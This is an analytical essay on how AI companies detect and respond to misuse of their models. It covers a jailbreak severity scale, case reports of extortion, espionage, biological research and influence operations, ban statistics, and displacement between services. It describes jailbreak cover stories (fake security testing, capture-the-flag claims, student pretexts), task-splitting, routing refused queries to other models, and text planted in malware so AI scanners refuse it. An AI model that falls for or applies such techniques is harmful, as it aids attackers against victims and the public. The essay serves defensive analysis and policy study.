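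User complaints can't reveal when a filter change lets dangerous requests through. A nurse whose question Fable 5 refuses will notice and may complain, but someone who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet. A developer that adjusts its filters mainly in response to complaints will tend to loosen them. To find out what each change lets through, the developer needs to repeat its red-teaming, including the bug bounty for biology.

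### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
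| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The total score puts each jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which gets CJS-4. Getting the model to produce a standard example from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

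Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if attackers could combine it with another weakness. The rule makes it harder for a developer to understate an unwelcome result, although the developer could still choose low scores for the four axes in the first place.

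By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would start at CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Fox Business reported a different account, in which the technique opened the model's full cyber abilities. That would put the capability gain close to the maximum. The scale would have made it clear that the capability gain was the point to settle, but Anthropic's draft leaves open who does the scoring. CNAS would have the government do it. CNAS's own proposed scale also has four axes, including one that Anthropic's lacks, for whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also on long, autonomous tasks. That difference mattered for Fable 5, because AISI's testers made quick progress on single questions and much less on long tasks.

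### When other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose that somebody had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Now suppose that somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases. (The rule against lowering a level applies within one assessment, so a new assessment can start lower if other tools have improved.)

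The scale therefore measures marginal risk. That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good. Blocking it may even do harm, since defenders also need to find flaws so they can repair them.

Absolute risk can rise even as a jailbreak's capability gain falls. The danger from rediscovering Log4Shell has fallen because defenders have had years to fix it. But suppose 100 criminal groups want to find a new kind of flaw. In March, only one model can find it, and five groups have a jailbreak for that model. By September, several rival models can find it without a jailbreak, and all 100 groups use them. The jailbreak's capability gain has dropped to zero, while the number of groups with the ability has risen from five to 100. If nobody has repaired the flaws in the meantime, the public is in much more danger,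 even though the jailbreak now counts as informational.

On 12 June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This comparison also does not show that the risks were acceptable.

A developer can also change the baseline by releasing new models. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report were its own, and each new model it releases adds to the tools against which it will score the next jailbreak. One remedy would be to publish a second score against a fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons.

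## Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude

Anthropic publishes reports on how people have misused Claude, including for extortion, espionage and research on dangerous viruses. Three of these reports appeared in 2025 and another in September 2026, with a study of 832 banned accounts in between. They are good evidence that Anthropic finds serious misuse and acts on it, but much weaker evidence that its response to each case made the next one harder to carry out.

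According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is responsible if they can, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve safeguards and share the findings with governments and other companies. A complete feedback loop would also include testing whether the new safeguards work and revising the estimate of the remaining risk, but the page lists neither step. Anthropic may do both in private, but its published cases rarely mention either.

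### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. In standing instructions to Claude, the criminal presented all this as authorised security testing.

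Anthropic's investigators found the case through ad hoc threat hunting, which means actively searching for misuse. They also used it to find another actor, who had spent nine months using Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Automatic detection worked much better against a North Korean group whose internet addresses security companies had already reported. In October 2024, automatic bans stopped two of the group's four new accounts before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two.

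After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts and gave its partners technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that could help them recognise the attacker. It also "began developing a tailored classifier" for this kind of activity and added a second detection method. This is the clearest link in the series between a case and a safeguard, though the quoted wording shows only that work on the classifier had started.

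Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, after discovering the extortion in June. Anthropic attributes the espionage to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

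Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it went unnoticed. The group breached several organisations before its sustained activity set off an alarm. Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, which suggests that some stayed active for part of that time.

The spies told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The extortionist had used almost the same story, and Anthropic had known about it since June. Anthropic has not said whether the tailored classifier was ready by September, whether it missed the new version of the story, or whether it was what eventually alerted Anthropic, which would make it a success. The story is hard to block because genuine security testers make the same requests, and the spies divided their work into small tasks that each looked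 legitimate.

In response, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It told the authorities and some of the affected organisations, but its public report contained no technical indicators, so other defenders could not use it to search their own networks for the group. By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing indicators for many of its cases.

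### What 832 banned accounts can show

Two cases can't show a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were not a random sample of the accounts banned for such activity that year, because the study included only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods.

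Anthropic compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use. The catalogue groups hundreds of techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The accounts produced 13,873 recorded actions, which matched 482 techniques and covered all 14 tactics. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

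Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the threat the person posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Srivastava's formula for misuse multiplies its factors, so the expected loss is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case would remain visible when one element was missing, for example when somebody had built working malware but had no known victim. Addition makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but the resulting score measures how worrying a case is, so an average score twice as high would not mean twice as much expected harm.

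The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. For better detection to explain all of the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting riskier attackers, relative to the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 riskier attackers and 800 less risky ones were active in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught and documented a quarter of each group in the first half, 33% of its cases would be riskier ones. If it then documented 64% of the riskier group and still a quarter of the others, the share would be 56%, with no change in the attackers.

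That would be a big change in six months, but it is possible, because Anthropic spent the year trying to improve its detection of these people. The score also depends on Anthropic's classifiers, which changed during the year. Guru and colleagues point out that attackers' methods shifted too. The use of Claude to identify accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But those figures come from the same selected accounts, so they can't rule out a change in selection. AI-assisted attackers probably did become more dangerous, given how much the models improved, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The study gives even less support to its claim that the number of such attackers is growing, since it does not count all of them.

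Its best finding is that the ATT&CK catalogue does not cover what set the espionage group apart. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It had built software around Claude that let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next and decide what to do with little human help. ATT&CK has entries for the individual techniques but none for an AI system that links them together and chooses between them, so an investigator who relied on the catalogue would have seen a fairly ordinary attacker.

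Anthropic says it is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE. Guru and colleagues also write that the company has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes of the model's internal activity, but elsewhere in the same article they describe the updates as still under way. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account, makes the more modest claim that the findings "helped inform" safeguards that block activities such as malware development on the strongest models. Neither account gives a detection rate from before or after the changes.

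### A Russian-linked group and a stolen key

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involves a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*, Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

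The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It used AI to check whether security products had started to detect its malware. When they had, AI agents modified the malware and retested it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally gain time once they can recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to build new ones, but automation makes that time much shorter.

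A July 2026 report by Microsoft supports part of this account by describing how the group attacks people through hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude, how investigators found it, or which safeguard changed as a result. Anthropic published indicators for the group and says in general terms that it disrupted every cyber operation in the report and strengthened its safeguards.

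The other case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it. While breaking into companies, they also stole keys the companies used for paid access to AI models. One attacker used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks, which included breaking into a French retail chain and continuing an operation against a nonprofit.

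A stolen key gives a criminal free computing power and hides their identity, because the activity appears to come from the customer who owns the key. Banning the criminal's own account doesn't stop this. Three weeks is a long time in this kind of crime. In another attack, the affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist used stolen keys for even longer, running a campaign against European political parties for a month.

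These cases bear on Anthropic's February assessment of biological risk, which judged it unlikely that an attacker would steal the key of a customer exempt from the classifiers. Nothing suggests that the keys stolen here had such an exemption. But criminals were collecting keys in bulk and testing what each one could do, so they might obtain an exempt key without setting out to steal one. Anthropic found and banned accounts linked to the affiliates, and it contacted victims and the authorities. It says it also "implemented measures" to detect these attackers in future, but it does not describe those measures.

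### Five biological research cases

Anthropic calls biological misuse one of the most serious risks of advanced AI, but the five biological cases in its September report don't begin until page 129. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its products may have been misused to develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

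| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Help with a grant application, and later with editing | The classifier blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | The classifiers confined the work to weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
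| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise them | Helped to build both | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Research help and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

All the researchers used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. The chikungunya case led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developer had also arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused.

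In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts involved and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The classifier had worked, but the platform's operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent sensitive questions to less restrictive models, because the developer described the job as fixing excessive refusals. It also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project. In September Anthropic was still banning accounts connected with the platform.

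### Why nobody could settle the researchers' intent

Each project had a plausible benign purpose. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people design vaccines or recognise a natural outbreak early, and some toxins are the basis of medicines. A scientist with good intentions and a careful weapons developer might therefore ask Claude the same questions. Anthropic adds that some researchers may not know the real purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

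Investigators therefore looked at the context. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, which could indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy about unpublished research. All of the users had hidden their location, but any scientist in a blocked country who wanted to use Claude would do the same.

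Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 projects of this kind serves a weapons programme. If every researcher in the country has to hide their location to use Claude, hiding it doesn't change that 1% probability. A military connection is more informative. If half of the weapons projects have one and 5% of the others do, finding one raises the probability to about 9%. A case can therefore deserve serious attention even though it is probably innocent.

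The researchers had broken Anthropic's rules on location, so the company could act without determining whether they intended harm. It cites those rules as the ground for banning both toxin researchers, and says it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, gave a stronger impression of harmful intent. It quotes Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber's description goes further than the evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

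In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, it gives a better idea of how common such work is than five selected cases do. But Anthropic does not say how many of the projects were dual-use, and it could count only users it had connected to an institution.

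### From older models to tighter limits

Anthropic says tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, clearly showed that these models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections in May 2025 was about a different risk, that novices might recreate a known weapon. Anthropic also designed the classifiers for novices, which is why they let most of the toxin research through.

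Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its newer models. It cites that uncertainty, rather than the five cases, as its reason for Fable 5's broad limits on biology questions. The cases also support those limits, because they show that experts doing dual-use research will go to some trouble to use Claude.

Under the older approach, the researcher in the bird flu case used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because stronger models blocked the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these two models. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data, with some ideas for studies. But the researcher kept going for weeks, so presumably found them useful. In February, Anthropic had assessed these weaker models as adding little risk even without working safeguards, and it now relies on that judgement for experts as well as novices.

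Some newer models lack Fable 5's limits. The researcher who worked on relatives of smallpox used Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. The application proposed removing a gene to weaken the virus, which has obvious medical uses, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect, and a classifier can't detect which the user intends.

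Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. This would be better than using a classifier to infer intent, but safety would then depend on how well the vetting works. The people in these cases used false identities, resellers and accounts that looked American. Some also had real academic positions, so they might have passed a check of credentials alone.

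### Which safeguards the cases changed

The September report also covers six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work, including a rocket guidance system in Yemen and an attack drone swarm in Russia. These cases led to some of the most specific changes reported in the series.

| Cases | Response that Anthropic reports | Change in tests or safeguards that it names |
|---|---|---|
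| Extortion, 2025 | Bans, indicators shared with partners | Started a tailored classifier and added a detection method |
| Espionage, 2025 | Bans, warnings to authorities and some victims | Improved cyber classifiers, early-detection prototypes |
| 832 banned accounts | Bans, findings shared with Verizon and MITRE | Updated classifiers and probes |
| Russian-linked group | Operation disrupted, indicators published | None specific to the case |
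| Extortion with a stolen key | Bans, contact with victims and authorities | Unspecified measures |
| Conventional weapons | Bans, some intelligence shared | New classifiers for explosives and weapons, new capability tests |
| Biological research | Bans, some intelligence shared | None specific to the cases |

Nearly everything in the table comes from Anthropic. But the bans and the shared intelligence are specific events, and the victims, officials and rival companies involved could contradict a false account of them. A statement that Anthropic has "strengthened" its safeguards is much harder to check. It could refer to a retrained classifier that stops most similar attacks, or to a new rule that catches one person's email addresses.

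The new weapons tests measure how well models can perform tasks such as designing a drone that hits a moving target, but not whether safeguards stop models from performing them. The tests are the best example in these reports of real misuse leading to a named area of testing, though Anthropic links them to weapons misuse in general and not to a single case. Anthropic does not report, for any of the cases, that it repeated the attacker's approach after a change and found that the approach failed.

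Anthropic has good reason to keep some details secret, because attackers read these reports too. But it did publish that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report on Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. Criminals would have learned very little from a similar figure for the extortion classifier.

Anthropic is more forthcoming about failures. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system kept running because it used AI models on local computers. These admissions make the reports more credible, and the Mali case shows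 why a ban may come too late to reduce the harm.

There is also some evidence that stronger safeguards change what people do. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities by training on its answers. Zhipu gave up because of the cyber classifiers and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff considered less protected. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable in the nine months its report covered, but Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about two of them.

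### Why the cases can't give a misuse rate

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the figures for the second half of 2025, which Anthropic updated in July 2026.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
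| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The cyber study covered 832 accounts over a full year, about one for every 1,700 accounts banned in the second half of 2025 alone. The ban totals are no better as a measure of misuse, because they include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic does not break them down by cause. They also count accounts rather than people. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and a criminal with a stolen key may not need an account.

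Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods, which could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or larger networks of fake accounts. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Bans that nobody appealed were probably wrong less often than those that were appealed, because someone with a good case is more likely to appeal than the owner of 1,000 fake accounts. If both groups were wrong equally often, about 1.2 million people or organisations would have lost accounts unfairly in six months, so the true number is probably much lower. Still, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, and the case studies leave out this harm from enforcement.

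The case studies can't be used to calculate a misuse rate because they don't include the total amount of misuse, including what Anthropic missed, or the total use of Claude. Anthropic also says that the cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Choosing cases this way can also create a false trend. Suppose a company publishes its 20 worst cases each year, and 1% of the misuse it detects is severe. In the first year it detects 200 cases, so two of the 20 in its report are severe. The next year it has better monitoring and detects 2,000, so all 20 in its report are severe. The severe share of published cases has risen from 10% to 100%, although the severe share of detected misuse is still 1%.

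All five biological cases involve trained scientists, while Anthropic's main worry in February was novices. The cases do not show that novices are harmless or rare, because Anthropic picked them partly to illustrate how hard it is to judge expert research.

A random sample of conversations, with people reviewing the results, would give a better estimate of the misuse rate. The sample would have to be very large to measure misuse involving biological weapons, but it could work for common misuse such as fraud. Anthropic would also need to plant test cases among the conversations to measure how many its reviewers missed. The sample would still exclude conversations under agreements that let Anthropic keep no records, and the chikungunya platform had used a service covered by such an agreement.

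## Google's and OpenAI's reports on misuse of their models

Google and OpenAI publish reports much like Anthropic's. Google usually adds that it has strengthened its classifiers and the model itself, while OpenAI mostly reports bans. Neither company's reports offer much evidence that a particular fix worked. Their cases also suggest that no developer can prevent misuse alone, because someone whom one company refuses or bans can switch to another company's model or to one that runs on their own computer.

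### What Google counts

Google's reports come from its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, spies and propagandists. The group published a study of Gemini misuse in January 2025 and has issued updates every few months since November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the September 2026 update draws on the group's tracking of attackers, the defences on Google's own platforms, and investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies after a break-in. Through Mandiant, Google learns about some attacks by investigating what happened to the victims, including attacks that used no Google model.

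Because of this wide scope, press coverage of the 2026 editions of Google's reports gives figures for hacking in general. Examples are the 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, and the 23,800 stolen passwords and keys on one attacker's server. These figures don't measure how many Gemini accounts Google disabled or how many harmful requests Gemini answered.

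In one September case, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. In another, a Chinese-linked espionage group asked Gemini to help design software that would probe networks on its own. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and projects involved. ynet's *גוגל* reports that a criminal group exploited AI safeguards by putting text about biological and nuclear weapons into its malicious code, so that AI security scanners would refuse to process the file and the code would escape inspection.

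In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but ten weeks later it had found one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent, which compared popular web software before and after security updates to work out what had been fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. It was connected to several leading companies' models and to local ones. Google learned of it from a server the attacker had left exposed, so similar systems may have been running earlier on servers that nobody found.

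NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google responded to the November cases by disabling the assets involved and using the findings to strengthen its classifiers and models. Google also gave its security customers rules for detecting ARTEX, an open-source attack tool that several groups had used. Unlike a change to Gemini, these rules work whichever model the attacker uses.

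### The hacker who said it was a game

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes one case from the first refusal to the reported fix. A China-linked hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system.

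The hacker seems to have learned from this and began many later requests with a similar story. They used it for phishing, for attacks on particular software and email services, and for building web shells, which give an intruder continuing control of a server. Google says this went on for several weeks.

Google disabled the hacker's assets and passed its findings to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Google says it has since strengthened both the classifiers and the model, "helping it to deny assistance with these types of attacks moving forward". It does not say how or when it detected the hacker, and it reports no new test results or revised risk estimate.

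Google also describes its fixes with almost the same sentence for most of the cases in the report, from malware that rewrites its own code to propaganda that had achieved nothing new. Readers can't tell whether Google retrained a classifier on this hacker's prompts or added them to a large pool of examples for the next model.

Three months later, some attackers were still posing as contestants or security researchers, according to El Balad's *قراصنة ترعاهم دول يستغلون Gemini في هجمات تجسسية متقدمة*, which summarises a report by The Hacker News. Steve Miller, who works on AI threats at Google, said Gemini had become better at recognising such role-playing. Google would expect to see this if its fix had worked, but Miller's remark is a general impression, without a success rate from before or after the change.

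Another case in the same November report would have made a good test. An Iranian group tried to get past Gemini's refusals by claiming to be a student with a final project or someone writing an article. If Google had retrained Gemini only on the contest story and Gemini had then refused the student story too, that would have been evidence that Gemini had learned to recognise the trick and not just the word "competition".

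The test would also have to include real contestants, whose questions Google says would be harmless. Suppose 10,000 people mention a contest in a month and ten of them are lying. A model that refused all of them would turn away 999 honest people for each attacker. A better classifier might use the rest of the conversation, since this hacker mentioned a contest only after asking about a compromised system and being refused. Google says it is still working on the balance between usefulness and security, and it doesn't report how often Gemini now refuses real contestants.

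### How OpenAI judges an operation's effect

OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven: two scams probably run from Cambodia, an apparent attempt to recruit American officials and analysts, and four covert influence operations. OpenAI mostly gives the number of accounts banned in each case in phrases such as "a cluster" or "a small set". Like Google and Anthropic, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so a misuse rate cannot be calculated from any of the three companies' reports.

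OpenAI does more than the other two to assess whether an operation achieved anything. It rates three of the four influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign has spread.

| Operation | What OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Posts typically got single-digit engagement, but some articles appeared on regional news sites | Low end of 4 |
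| Pro-Russian articles for African readers, many under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist | Little effect on social media, but news sites published the articles | Low end of 4 |
| Posts for Rybar, a Russian network | Wide spread across social media, with no pickup by mainstream news | Top end of 3 |

Category 4 means a campaign has reached mainstream media, so a few articles on small news sites can outrank a network whose main channel has 1.4 million subscribers. The scale measures where a message travelled, not whether anyone believed it or how much of its reach was due to AI.

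OpenAI has some evidence on how much AI contributes to a post's reach. A Rybar user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same prompt produced both tweets, the audience mattered far more than the text. Banning the ChatGPT account removed an easy way to write posts but didn't reduce Rybar's following.

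Scams are harder to assess because most of the evidence comes from the scammers. Their messages suggested that one fake dating agency was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. There was clearer evidence that they were scammers, since one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

The February report doesn't mention any change to a model or classifier resulting from the seven cases. The June 2025 edition says only that each disruption allows OpenAI to "refine our defenses". OpenAI may well have made changes that it didn't publish, but outsiders can connect its cases only to bans and public warnings, not to a safeguard that would prevent similar misuse by other users.

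### When a refused user goes elsewhere

OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

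OpenAI searched for the campaign online and found a rare hashtag from the progress report, along with memes that its own models did not seem to have made. In another document, the user claimed that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download. Another AI may have done the job ChatGPT refused, but people may also have done it themselves, since the user's request already contained a six-part plan and hundreds of people reportedly worked on such operations. ChatGPT's refusal worked, but the campaign still went ahead. It got very little attention, and the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on one platform had 108 views.

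Displacement is the movement of misuse from one service to another after a refusal, a ban or a new safeguard. It can make a developer's residual risk fall while the total across all services stays the same or rises. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a company's model, and 20 succeed. After the company improves its safeguards, half the attempts move to other services, and 5 of the remaining 500 succeed.

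| What happens to the 500 attempts that leave | Successes at the company | Successes elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (nobody leaves) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The people give up | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| They move to a model where 2% succeed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| They move to a model where 10% succeed | 5 | 50 | 55 |

In all three cases, the company can truthfully report a 75% fall, but the public is better off only if fewer than 3% of the displaced attempts succeed. Which case is realistic depends on the task. A downloadable model trained not to refuse will answer almost anything. It may not be good enough to help with a difficult attack, but it is probably as good as ChatGPT at writing insulting comments about a politician.

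Many attackers use several companies' models. The writer of the pro-Russian articles for Africa used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. According to Help Net Security, a Chinese-linked espionage group used a tool called CC Switch to query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for attack code and phishing messages.

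These cases show that switching models is easy, but not that a ban caused anyone to switch, since people also combine models with different strengths. The Zhipu case is better evidence that safeguards cause switching, because Anthropic says Zhipu turned to other models as a result of Fable's classifiers.

Some attackers avoid commercial services. Google's November 2025 report describes malware that APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the malware prompted a version of Qwen on the hosting site Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting documents. It probably used stolen access tokens. Disabling Gemini accounts would not have stopped it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the Chinese-linked group UNC6508 ran a local model inside cloud systems it had broken into. This used the victims' computing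 power and, as ynet points out, avoided the monitoring on commercial services.

A banned user can return to the same model through somebody else's account. Google found underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", selling stolen access to leading models as well as jailbroken versions. Help Net Security gives prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Victims of this kind of theft have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average underground prices for AI account credentials more than doubled during the year. Google attributes the increase to demand. Bans could also have contributed by making ordinary accounts harder to keep, but we can't separate the two effects using prices alone.

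Safeguards are still useful. Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, and a ban makes access harder still. Somebody who has to steal an account or set up a local model loses time and may make a mistake that exposes them. Many less committed attackers will presumably give up.

A less obvious drawback of displacement is that the developer can no longer see what the attacker is doing. The Iranian group that posed as a student also pasted a script into Gemini containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operations because one person wanted help editing the prose in their progress reports. Had that person used a local model for editing too, OpenAI would have recorded less misuse and known much less about the operations.

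### What companies tell each other

If attackers move between companies' services, the companies need to share information about them. OpenAI began investigating the African articles after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that carried them. Each company could see only part of the operation. OpenAI had the prompts, including instructions the user attributed to a manager, while Meta had the pages and the locations of the people running them.

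The Frontier Model Forum provides a more formal channel. It announced in March 2025 that its members, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has achieved. OpenAI's February report doesn't credit the Forum with any of its cases or say how Meta's lead reached OpenAI. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't name the recipients or say what they did with it.

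The case of the espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex shows how companies could benefit from sharing evidence of misuse. Google had evidence that the group was misusing two competitors' models. If Google passed on the details, Anthropic and OpenAI could have looked for the matching accounts and banned them at about the same time. Simultaneous bans are much harder to get around than bans a month apart, because the group would have to find three new accounts or fall back on a weaker model.

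Companies could also share the cover stories attackers use. The hacker in Google's report, like the extortionist and the spies in Anthropic's 2025 reports, presented an attack as legitimate security work. A shared collection of such prompts would let each company test its model against tricks that had worked on another company's model. They could do this without exchanging personal data.

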